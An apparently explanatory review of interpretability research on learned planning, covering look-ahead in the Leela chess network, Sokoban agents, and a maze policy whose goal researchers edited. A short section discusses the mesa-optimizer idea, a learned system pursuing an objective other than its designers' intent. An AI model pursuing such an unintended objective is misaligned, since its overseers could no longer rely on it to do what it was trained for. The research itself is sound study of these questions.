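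This limits what we can learn from Leela about model-free learning. The Sokoban agents learned only from rewards, so if they plan, they must have learned to because planning earned reward. Leela's network learned from the choices of a planner that had a perfect transition model. The network also has some of the rules built in. Its input for each square lists which other squares some type of piece could reach from there in one move, and a filter removes illegal moves from its output.

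But the training target contains only one number for each legal move and doesn't record the continuations that the search explored. The network could match many targets by recognising patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. It is therefore an open question whether the network also looks ahead, and researchers can investigate this with the same kinds of probes and interventions as in Sokoban.

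Learning to copy a search is also different from learning to play well without one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that a search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search, and that such a player will reach different positions from one that can. They trained a newer Leela network further through self-play without tree search, so that it learned from the results of its own moves. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%. This training is closer to how the Sokoban agents learned, but the network had first been trained to imitate a search, so any look-ahead in it could still come from that earlier training.

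Other networks have learned chess from a program that searches. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its rating in fast games on the website Lichess as 2895. But in a tournament against other programs it was rated only 2299, so Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster". The DeepMind network evaluated the position after every legal move, whereas Leela's policy head needs only the current position. In the comparison by Monroe and colleagues, a newer Leela network using only its policy head reached 2374.

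### Where the network could store a future move

The main study of look-ahead in Leela is *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). It examines a network with 109 million parameters. Like most language models, the network is a transformer, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of a sequence of words. Each square has its own list of 768 activations, which the network updates over 15 layers.

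Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. These weights change with the board position, unlike the weights fixed by training.

In its last step, the network scores each move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it moves to, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network might also store future moves at the squares those moves involve.

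Leela normally receives the last eight positions of a game. The researchers first retrained the network to work from the current position alone, so that they could alter a board without inventing a matching history. The retrained network played as well as the original.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Even strong human players do not calculate ahead in every position, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where look-ahead would be especially useful. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a listed best line of play for both sides.

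Here, "move" means one player's turn, though chess players often count a turn by each side as a single move. The first move is the one the network must choose now, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's next move.

The researchers used a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, to remove puzzles that simple pattern recognition might solve. A puzzle had to pass three tests:

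- The small network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves.
- The large network gave at least 50% to every one of them.
- The small network gave at least 50% to the opponent's first reply, so the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn captures it. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. The puzzle tests look-ahead because the first move gives up a knight, and only the third move shows why this is worthwhile.

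### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with activations from another input. For the knight puzzle, the researchers made a second version of the board with a small change at h6 that meant moving the knight to g6 was no longer a good move. They ran the network on both boards and recorded its activations. Then they ran it on the original board again, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the network now gave the knight move a lower probability, that square must have held information that the network was using.

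The square where the substitution had its largest effect changed from layer to layer. In an early layer, it was h6, where the two boards differed. In the middle layers, it was h4, which the rook would reach on the third move. In the late layers, it was g6, the target of the knight's move. The rook's future square therefore mattered before the network had selected its present move.

The same pattern appeared across the whole set of puzzles. The researchers measured each effect as a drop in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

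The comparison used the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These effects averaged only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 37%. This is a demanding comparison for the third move's target square, because it uses the largest of 61 effects in each puzzle.

The choice of altered boards could have biased the result. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept only those that reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but barely changed the small network's probability for it. This guaranteed that the changes would affect Leela's output, but did not determine where in the network the effect would appear. The researchers did not adjust their filters to improve the patching results.

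The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation. Another possibility is that removing information about the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look any worse.

### From the third move back to the first

If the network uses the third move to choose the first, information has to travel between their squares. Jenner and colleagues patched one attention head at a time and found that one in layer 12 had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of that head's 4,096 attention weights carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

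They then set this single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so it is remarkable that one can matter this much. In most puzzles, however, the effect was smaller than 1.5, so this connection cannot be the only way the network uses future moves.

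Other heads seem to help compute what the third move would achieve. The researchers found 22 heads whose attention follows the way a knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, and they call these piece-movement heads. If a rook is going to move to h4, the network could use the rook heads to find which squares the rook would attack from there.

To test this, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's target square. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move. They used only puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move, so that there was still something to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

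### Reading the third move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move from the activations. It takes the first move's target square as given and scores every square y as a possible target for the third move:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c

Here t is the first move's target square, and h(y) and h(t) are the activations at squares y and t. U and V are learned weights that reduce the 768 activations at each square to 32 numbers. The probe multiplies the two short lists number by number, then adds up the products and a constant c to get a score for y. It picks the square with the highest score. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece will come from.

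The probe predicted the target square of the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy on puzzles held out of its training. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, and it reached only 15%. So the probe could not have computed the move by itself from an arbitrary encoding of the board.

The control does not rule out that the trained network represents which pieces attack which squares, and that this helps a probe predict the third move even if the network never represents that move. The attention experiments make this explanation less likely because they show that the network uses information from the third move's square in the way look-ahead would require.

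When Sandmann and colleagues applied the same filters, they obtained 23,601 solved puzzles, and their probe reached 90%. This supports the original figures but is not an independent replication, because they studied the same network and built on the same code.

### Lines of five and seven moves

Cruz (2025) studied longer lines in the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves go to the same square, giving each move a digit and using the same digit for moves that share a square. The knight puzzle is a 112 because the knight's move and the pawn's capture go to the same square and the rook goes to a different one. In a 123, all three moves go to different squares.

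Patching the fifth move's target square had a clear effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent captures a piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a new square. The effect was moderate in 11234 puzzles, where the last three moves all go to different squares. It was almost absent in 11233 puzzles, where the player's last move goes to the square the opponent has just moved to, as in a recapture.

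The same order appeared for the third move in three-move puzzles and, less consistently, for the seventh move in longer ones. Cruz concludes that the network has learned a mechanism that responds to how moves relate to each other, wherever in the line they occur. The head in layer 12 fits this account in most groups, since in some five-move puzzles it carries information from the fifth move's square straight to the first. But it did not behave as predicted in 12334 puzzles.

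The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues found is more important in lines that end in checkmate, whereas another head in the same layer is more important in lines that do not. In three-move puzzles of types 122 and 123, no single head had a strong effect. The network may spread the computation across many heads in these puzzles, or it may look ahead less.

Cruz reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead. This counts the present move as the first, so the seventh is six turns away and the player's fourth in the line. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, because patching its square had a small effect and a probe found the move only slightly more often in Leela than in a random network. The evidence for the fifth move is much stronger.

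Probes could also find the opponent's second and fourth moves, although patching the squares of those moves again had no strong direct effect. The fourth move was harder to find than the player's own fifth move. A program that worked through the line one turn at a time would have to choose the fourth move before the fifth, so the network may not work this way.

Miłosz and colleagues tested how often a newer Leela network solves forced checkmates using one pass per move. They count only the winner's moves, as is usual in chess, so a checkmate in five takes nine turns.

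| Winner's moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Longer puzzles require the network to find more good moves in a row, but this explains only part of the decline. After the right first move, a checkmate in five becomes a checkmate in four, and the network solves 77.2% of those. If the resulting positions are typical checkmates in four, the network finds the first move of a checkmate in five only about 75% of the time, compared with 94% for a checkmate in three. This gap is consistent with look-ahead that becomes less reliable with distance, but also with reliance on patterns, since a pattern covering nine turns will rarely occur in training.

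### More than one line at a time

Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line and did not test whether the network compares that line with others. Cruz therefore looked for positions with two promising first moves, each with at least 30% probability and a fairly predictable continuation. About 600 of more than four million puzzles met all the conditions.

Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. The network therefore seems to represent a continuation for each candidate move and to use both continuations. This is good evidence that it looks ahead along more than one line, although the four groups of puzzles were small (36 to 111 puzzles each).

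It is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the probability of one strong candidate tends to raise the other's. The network could score each line separately, without comparing them before the output. Cruz's results for the layer-12 head suggest that it does, since the head seemed to carry information within each line but not between them.

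Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with components that each respond to a narrower pattern, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. For each of the two moves the network rated highest in a position, they identified the 100 components with the most influence. On average, only 7% of the components in the two sets combined were in both. That share was below 2% when the network rated one move clearly above the other.

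Cruz's results therefore do not show search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it. The results suggest that the network generates more than one short line, but not that it predicts each line's outcome and uses those predictions to choose between them.

### What the selected puzzles can show

The results establish what Jenner and colleagues claim, that look-ahead exists in this network. They explicitly do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. We also can't infer how often it does from the 2.5% of puzzles that passed their filters. They discarded the easier puzzles because heuristics might be enough to solve them, but the network may sometimes look ahead in those too.

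The filters also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply went to the same square as the first move, from 47% to 83%. In the selected puzzles, this was usually because the player had sacrificed a piece there. Most effects were much weaker in the remaining 17%, where setting the crucial weight in the layer-12 head to zero had less effect than removing the other 4,095 weights. The average of 1.88 therefore mostly reflects positions with sacrifices.

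Including only puzzles that Leela solved was reasonable, because a network that gets a puzzle wrong may never have represented the best line. But this also excluded positions where the network looks ahead correctly and then plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues later found such positions.

Even without these filters, puzzles would be a poor sample of chess positions. Lichess generates them automatically from human games, keeping positions where only one move preserves the player's advantage, while many other positions have several reasonable moves. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of their Leela network only on puzzles, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 260 rating points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Whatever helps a network solve puzzles may therefore contribute much less to its ordinary play.

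### How far this meets the conditions for planning

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The chess results are best evidence for the last of these, that plans affect action. When researchers changed the activations at a future move's square, or cut a single connection from that square, the network became less likely to choose the right move now.

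There is also good evidence that the network forms short plans in the selected positions. It represents its own first and third moves, often the fifth, and some information about the opponent's replies. Cruz could not rule out that this is sophisticated pattern matching. But the network is still looking ahead if it recognises a pattern that includes a move it could make two turns later and uses that move to choose the present one.

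The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less complete. Blocking the piece-movement heads suggests that the network's choice depends on what a piece would do from its future square. The patching results also fit evaluation, because the substituted activations came from a board where the first move no longer worked. However, neither experiment shows what the network predicts as the outcome of a line, or that it rejects a line because of that prediction. Researchers saw a Sokoban network drop a route that would have blocked another box, but the chess experiments include no comparable case.

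## Chess positions where look-ahead is overridden

Jenner and colleagues examined puzzles that Leela had solved and left open how its network combines look-ahead with simple heuristics. The puzzles Leela fails can help answer this. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands in which the network shows the usual signs of look-ahead and ranks the right move first partway through its computation, yet plays a different move. They first posted the study in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* and later revised and retitled it.

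### Reading a move after each layer

Leela's policy head normally turns the activations from the last of 15 layers into move probabilities. Each layer adds to the activations it receives, so the policy head can also process activations from an earlier layer. Sandmann and colleagues zeroed out everything the later layers would have added, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the policy head. This technique, called the logit lens, comes from research on language models.

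The readings could have been meaningless, because the policy head learned to work with the last layer only. The researchers therefore tested the readings by using them to choose moves in games against one another. A player using only the network's input had a rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 after layer 5, 1082 after layer 10 and 1670 after layer 13, and the complete network reached 2268. (The layers are numbered from 0, and layer 13 is the second to last.) The readings evidently contain information about good moves, and more than half of the gain comes in the last four layers.

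In a forgotten puzzle, the correct first move has the highest probability after some earlier layer but not in the final output. The name is figurative, since the network produces only one output and never selects that move.

In one forgotten puzzle, White can capture on g7 with a rook, giving check. Black recaptures, but the rook has opened a line between the queens, so White's queen can take Black's. The network instead moves its king to f1.

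| Reading | Rook takes g7 | King to f1 |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 53.0% | 0.1% |
| After layer 10 | 82.7% | 0.3% |
| After layer 12 | 80.7% | 6.2% |
| After layer 13 | 50.8% | 30.4% |
| Final output | 31.6% | 53.0% |

According to Stockfish, White is ahead by the equivalent of about six pawns after the rook's capture, and behind by about two and a half after the king move.

The rook's capture already led after layer 0, long before the head in layer 12 could have moved information back from the third move. The main alternative in the early layers was a bad capture by the queen, so the earliest readings probably reflect a simple rule that favours captures. The example clearly shows a good move losing its lead, but it doesn't show that look-ahead had produced that lead.

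### Signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

To find out whether look-ahead was involved, Sandmann and colleagues applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to the Lichess puzzles. They also kept only puzzles where the network found the rest of the winning line when given the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice.

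They then repeated the three main experiments from the earlier study:

- **Patching.** The target square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers.
- **Cutting one connection.** Setting the crucial attention weight in layer 12 to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6%, it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.
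- **Probing.** A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles.

The patching and cutting effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Probe accuracy may be lower partly because these puzzles are harder, since probes on a network with random weights also did worse on them.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead operates normally in these positions. "Normally" may be too strong, since we would also expect smaller effects and a less accurate probe if the network had worked out the line less completely. But the results rule out a general breakdown of look-ahead.

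A further experiment tested whether look-ahead had put the correct move in the lead. It used 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had indicated look-ahead and the correct move still led after layer 13. Cutting the layer-12 connection removed the move from the lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, and cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised this to 44.4%. Cutting each head's strongest other connection instead removed it in only 7.5%. The first two figures are lower bounds on how often look-ahead put the move in the lead, because information about the third move can travel by other routes. In many of the puzzles, though, the correct move may have led for some simpler reason, as it seems to have done early in the rook example.

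In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head, which predicts the outcome of the game, gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the network's own choice. The researchers got these estimates by playing each move and giving the value head the new board. On the original board, it put the chance of winning at only 21.6% on average, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. The 97.0% result therefore shows that the network can recognise a winning position once it is on the board, but not that it can predict the position a move earlier.

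### A late shift towards safe moves

In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong when a sacrifice wins.

They measured this preference with parts of an old version of Stockfish, which scored positions by rules that its programmers wrote by hand. One rule scores the safety of the player's king, and another scores the opponent's threats. If c is such a score, s the present position and s′ the position after move m, a layer's preference for c is

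Σ π(m) × [c(s′) − c(s)]

where π(m) is the probability of m in that layer's reading. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

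This pattern only shows that caution increases in the layers where the correct move often loses its lead. To test whether the caution is responsible, the researchers calculated which change to the activations would most increase each preference. Averaging over positions gave a direction v, a list of 768 numbers. They could then steer the network by adding or subtracting v at every square:

h′ = h + α × |h| × v

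Here h is the list of activations at a square, |h| is the average magnitude of these lists in that layer, and α sets the strength. With the best setting, α = −0.5 after layer 13, the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats and solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The researchers had chosen this setting on a different set of 10,000 puzzles, where it led the network to solve 519 more puzzles but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

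The 71.7% alone does not show that steering removed an override. Most puzzle solutions are aggressive moves, so pushing the network towards aggression would help even if nothing had suppressed the right move. In the set of 10,000, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles whose solution had not ranked first in any layer. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but those may have been closer to being solved already.

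Two other results make the override more plausible. First, in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still led after the last layer's attention heads. Only the layer's feed-forward part remained, and it processes each square separately, so it cannot bring in information from elsewhere on the board. Second, the researchers steered the network towards aggression after layer 2. In the 240 forgotten puzzles where this recovered the correct move, the move's probability changed little in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the last layer. If steering had mainly helped the network find the move, the gain should have come earlier.

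It is less certain that the late layers suppress the move because it is unsafe. People designed Stockfish's safety scores, which measure only the position after one move, and the network may represent safety differently or not at all. Steering with other scores also helped, though usually less. The researchers checked whether their safety scores were just detecting captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this explained only part of the effect. They have not identified the units that implement the preference or traced how those units override the correct move.

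Forgotten puzzles were also found in four other Leela networks, but the steering and look-ahead experiments were run on only one network. We therefore have good evidence that solutions often lose their lead in networks of this family, but the evidence about why this happens comes from a single network.

### Whether training asked for the wrong move

Leela's policy head learned to imitate a search that it also guides, so a cautious policy could make that search neglect sacrifices. Training would then have rewarded the network for choosing the safe move, and forgetting a puzzle's solution would not be a failure by the standard the network was trained to meet.

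Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on every forgotten puzzle. The search placed an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. In 77.5% of puzzles, the reading after layer 13 was closer to the search's distribution of visits, which is the training target, than the final output was. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have been penalised for the move it now plays, and the last layer would usually have increased the penalty.

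This explanation attributes the failure to what the network learned, since the training objective would have favored the right move. The positions most likely never occurred in training. A preference for safe moves would have reduced the average error on the positions that did occur, and the network also applies it to rare positions where it leads to the wrong move.

The last layer also corrects mistakes in solved puzzles, where the reading after layer 13 put the correct move first only 76.7% of the time and the last layer corrected the other 23.3%. Whatever suppresses sacrifices in forgotten puzzles may be part of the same computation that makes these corrections.

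### The objection that it is all heuristics

The argument so far depends on look-ahead being a real computation that competes with heuristics. A sceptic could reply that researchers have mistaken a large collection of heuristics for an algorithm.

The best evidence that this can happen comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete sums such as "226 − 68 =" and found that about 200 units in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for the models to answer correctly. Most of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. No single unit computes 158, but many of them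 make it slightly more likely, and their combined effect makes it the most likely answer.

The researchers sorted 91% of the important units into such types and then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. When they switched off units from several of the types that applied to a sum, accuracy fell much further.

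Nikankin and colleagues used many of the same methods as the chess and Sokoban studies, so their findings bear on those results. In one model, they could use a probe to decode the correct answer from the activations from layer 16 onwards, and they used patching to identify the components that affected the output. A probe can therefore succeed, and patching can show a causal effect, even when a network relies on a collection of heuristics.

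Similar rules occur in OthelloGPT, a language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that short sets of if-then conditions can describe many of its units, especially in layers 5 and 6. Removing units for a particular direction on the board lowered the probability of the corresponding legal moves. Replacing units with the written rules preserved most of the network's accuracy, although the rules did not capture everything it computed. Whether an Othello move is legal depends only on the present board, so these heuristics show what a network can do when its task does not require look-ahead.

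### How to tell an algorithm from a collection of heuristics

The two accounts differ over how a network's parts combine, not over whether the parts are simple, because every algorithm consists of simple parts. The kernel that extends a Sokoban path one square to the right is as simple as any rule in OthelloGPT. In the arithmetic case, most of the heuristics contribute to the answer separately, and their order makes no difference. In a planning algorithm, the result of one step becomes the input to the next, so changing an intermediate result should predictably change everything that depends on it.

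The Sokoban interventions test this directly. When Bush and colleagues wrote a later step into the agent's planned route, the agent changed what it did with a box at the current step. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between two competing routes, both routes stayed active. We would not expect these results from a collection of separate heuristics.

The chess interventions are less decisive, because they mostly removed information about a future move or replaced it with information from a board where the plan failed. Nobody has written a different third move into Leela's activations and shown that the network then chooses the first move that would prepare for it. But the connection from the third move's square back to the first move's square is hard to explain if every heuristic evaluates only the present move.

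The accounts also differ in how far a network's ability should extend beyond its training examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a general test. Researchers repeatedly train a model on small artificial data sets that fit a proposed set of rules, then check whether its outputs on new cases follow those rules. A network that has learned a planning algorithm should be able to solve longer problems up to some identifiable limit, whereas one that relies on heuristics should fail on problems its training examples didn't cover.

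Taufeeque and colleagues came close to this when they scaled up one set of weights and their network then solved larger levels. In chess, Cruz found similar mechanisms for moves at different distances, which favours an algorithm, but also found that these mechanisms depended heavily on the type of position, as they might if the network had learned a patchwork of patterns.

The evidence that these networks use more than heuristics is therefore strong for how a Sokoban agent routes single boxes, moderate for short tactical lines in chess, and weak for the order in which a Sokoban agent moves its boxes, which nobody has explained in terms of the network's weights.

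The forgotten puzzles show that the two accounts are partly compatible. Leela's network can represent a future move and use it to raise the probability of the right first move, while other learned preferences raise the probability of a safe move by more. Finding look-ahead in a network therefore does not show that look-ahead determines what the network does. In the rook puzzle, a researcher who predicted the network's move from its look-ahead would have predicted the capture on g7, but the network moves its king.

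## Whether the networks represent the value of their goals

A plan for pushing a box onto a target describes how the box will get there, but it need not include any estimate of how good that outcome would be. The rats seem to have represented both how to get the pellets and what the pellets were worth, because they pressed less once the pellets were spoiled, even though nothing else had changed. Researchers have strong evidence that the Sokoban networks represent plans, but much less evidence that they represent what those plans are worth.

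### The critic

The DRC certainly computes one kind of value, an estimate v of the total future reward, in a part of the network called the critic.

The critic estimates the total reward the agent can still expect, not the value of any particular outcome. The total includes the points for each box, the bonus for finishing and the penalties for the steps in between. Like a cached value, the estimate is a single number that doesn't show how much each part contributed. It also has no effect on the agent's moves after training. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for their 2024 study, the critic and the policy take their input from the same 256 units, and neither receives the other's output. Leela also has separate outputs for policy and value, and they disagreed about nearly all the forgotten puzzles.

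The DRC might still compute the values of individual plans somewhere before its final layers. The 2024 study looked for these values by training a probe to predict the critic's output. Given the whole board's activations, the probe explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that output, depending on the layer. This is unsurprising, since the critic computes its estimate from the last layer's activations.

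A probe that read only the activations averaged over the whole board did almost as well, explaining 95.2% to 99.5% of the variance, even though averaging discards all information about location. The researchers think these probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent was going to step on, because that number almost fully determines the expected reward. If so, a probe can recover the critic's estimate from the plan alone, so its success isn't evidence that the network separately represents how good the outcome is.

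A probe that read one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2% of the variance. If the network attached a value to each plan, the probe's readings along a good route might differ from those along a bad one. The researchers looked for this difference by eye and found none. However, they had trained the probe to predict a single number for the whole board. The value of a rejected route would differ from that number, so the probe could fit its training data without learning how the network stored such values. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't attach a value to each plan.

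### Path strength as an action value

The same research group later proposed that the network's plan itself represents the values. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), another version of their analysis of the network's weights, compares the activations in the path channels to Q, the value of an action in a state. Each activation corresponds to a direction and a square, much as each Q value corresponds to an action and a state. Positive and negative activation spread along a path, as information about reward would, and when two directions compete, the one with the stronger activation usually wins.

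The comparison fails when it comes to length. With a step cost of 0.1 and a discount of 3% per step, the value of a push should depend on the value Q′ of the next push as follows:

Q = −0.1 + 0.97 × Q′

Suppose that every step of a route is a push and that the last push earns 11 points, 1 for putting the last box on its target and 10 for finishing the level. That push is then worth 10.9, and the one before it about 10.5. The first push is worth about 8.5 on a seven-step route and about 6.5 on a thirteen-step route, so an agent choosing by these values would take the shorter route.

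The path activations do not include the step cost, and in the two-route experiment the network kept the thirteen-step route over the seven-step one. Its usual preference for short routes comes from how fast paths grow, so the path channels don't need to represent that a route is short.

Activation does fade along very long paths, which looks a little like discounting. But the fading did not make the network choose the shorter route in this experiment, and it also stops the network from solving large levels. The critic probably responds to length, though. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it counts the active squares in the path channels. So the network may well compute a number that falls as the plan gets longer, without using it to choose between routes.

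The path activations could be read as simpler values that treat every route to a target as equally good, but this reading leaves no way to distinguish a valuable route from a possible one. In Sokoban all targets are worth the same, so training never required the network to represent how good a target is separately from whether a box can reach it. Researchers would need targets that differ in worth to find out whether a network can separate the two.

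### The mesa-optimizer claim

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019 because a learned system with its own objective might pursue something other than what its designers trained it to do. Other researchers later argued that transformers that perform linear regression internally are mesa-optimizers, but linear regression does not involve acting in an environment. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their Sokoban network is an agentic mesa-optimizer, and that this settles whether such systems exist.

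They make a serious case that parts of the network correspond to all four components a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for deciding what to explore next, and a value function for choosing a plan at the end. The path channels hold candidate routes, the extension kernels contain part of a transition model, and competition between directions selects a route. Nobody programmed this procedure, and it produces new routes on boards the network has not encountered before.

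The missing step cost strengthens the case in one respect, because if the network selects plans by a criterion that differs from its training reward, that criterion seems to belong to the network itself. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the difference harmless, since the network usually finds short routes anyway.

For a single box, it is reasonable to attribute to the network an end state that its computation works towards. The network marks the targets and grows routes backwards from them, so if the targets were somewhere else, the routes would lead there. Selecting a connected path would not obviously be enough on its own, since water spreading through a maze first reaches the exit by the shortest path, although nothing in the water represents distance or the exit.

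In a more demanding sense, an objective also ranks end states or the ways of reaching them. The A* algorithm has such an objective because it compares the costs of routes. If a programmer raises the cost of crossing certain squares, A* can return a different route while the rest of the procedure stays the same. Nobody has found a comparable quantity in the DRC. Its preference for short routes results from how its paths grow, so changing the preference would mean changing how they grow.

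The claim is therefore well supported if a mesa-optimizer only has to search for a route to an end state, but not established if it has to represent an objective and use it to score plans. Even the weaker version covers only how the network routes single boxes, because no one has explained how it chooses between complete solutions to a level.

### Changing the goal of a maze network

An earlier study came closer to changing a network's goal directly. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that had learned by model-free training to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

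They analysed about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the two places diverged. Using three measures of distance, they could predict which way the network would go with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese still mattered after they controlled for walking distance. An agent that chose by route length would be no more attracted to cheese just behind a wall than to cheese the same number of steps away across the maze. The network's behaviour looks more like a pull towards a nearby cue, as with the chicks that kept approaching their retreating food bowl.

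Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese had been in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it had been in the same place. They could also redirect the network by setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The network then often walked towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. However, some places were hard to steer it to, and moving the cheese itself worked better.

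Mini and colleagues subtracted a "cheese vector" from the network's activations. This vector was the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Across 100 mazes, subtracting it substantially reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese. The intervention resembles devaluation, but they found that it often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. A rat that cannot see the lever will also press it less, and we would not conclude that it has stopped wanting food.

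Adding the vector had no effect, though it should have strengthened the pull if the vector represented how good the cheese was. The pull may already have been as strong as it could get, but the simpler explanation is that the vector mostly represents that there is cheese in a certain place. Taufeeque and colleagues later cited this work among studies that identify what a network represents without analysing the algorithm it has learned. The maze experiments show that researchers can edit a network's destination, but not whether the network also represents how good that destination is.

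### Published devaluation tests

A direct test would change the value of an outcome and nothing else. This is hard to do with a trained network. Suppose researchers fix the weights of the DRC and make one target worthless. The DRC can't detect the change, because its only input is the picture of the board, which stays the same. It will keep pushing boxes to that target whether or not it represents value. Like the thirsty rat that has never drunk sucrose while thirsty, it has had no chance to change its evaluation.

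Researchers have dealt with this problem in two ways. One is to let the agent learn about the change. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a test of local change adaptation, which measures how fast a reinforcement learning program adapts after one part of its environment changes. The test is modelled on experiments with rodents and people. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a simplified version in which an agent can finish at either of two places, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. The first then drops to 1, and nothing signals the change. To pass, the agent has to choose well everywhere, including in areas it has not recently visited, so its learning must spread new information widely. Because the agent can keep adjusting its weights, however, the test measures how it learns, not what a fixed network represents.

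The other way is to supply the goal as an input. Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, built a simulated robot with two sources of action. A habitual system produces an intention z₁ from what the robot observes, and a goal-directed system uses a learned world model to find an intention z₂ that should lead to a goal image. The robot acts on a weighted average of the two:

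z = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Each intention's weight is one divided by its variance, so the less uncertain system has more influence. In an invented example, −1 means left and +1 means right. If the habitual intention is −1 with a weight of 4 and the goal-directed intention is +1 with a weight of 16, the weighted average is +0.6 and the robot goes right. If long practice raises the habit's weight to 100, the average becomes −0.72 and the robot goes left despite the goal.

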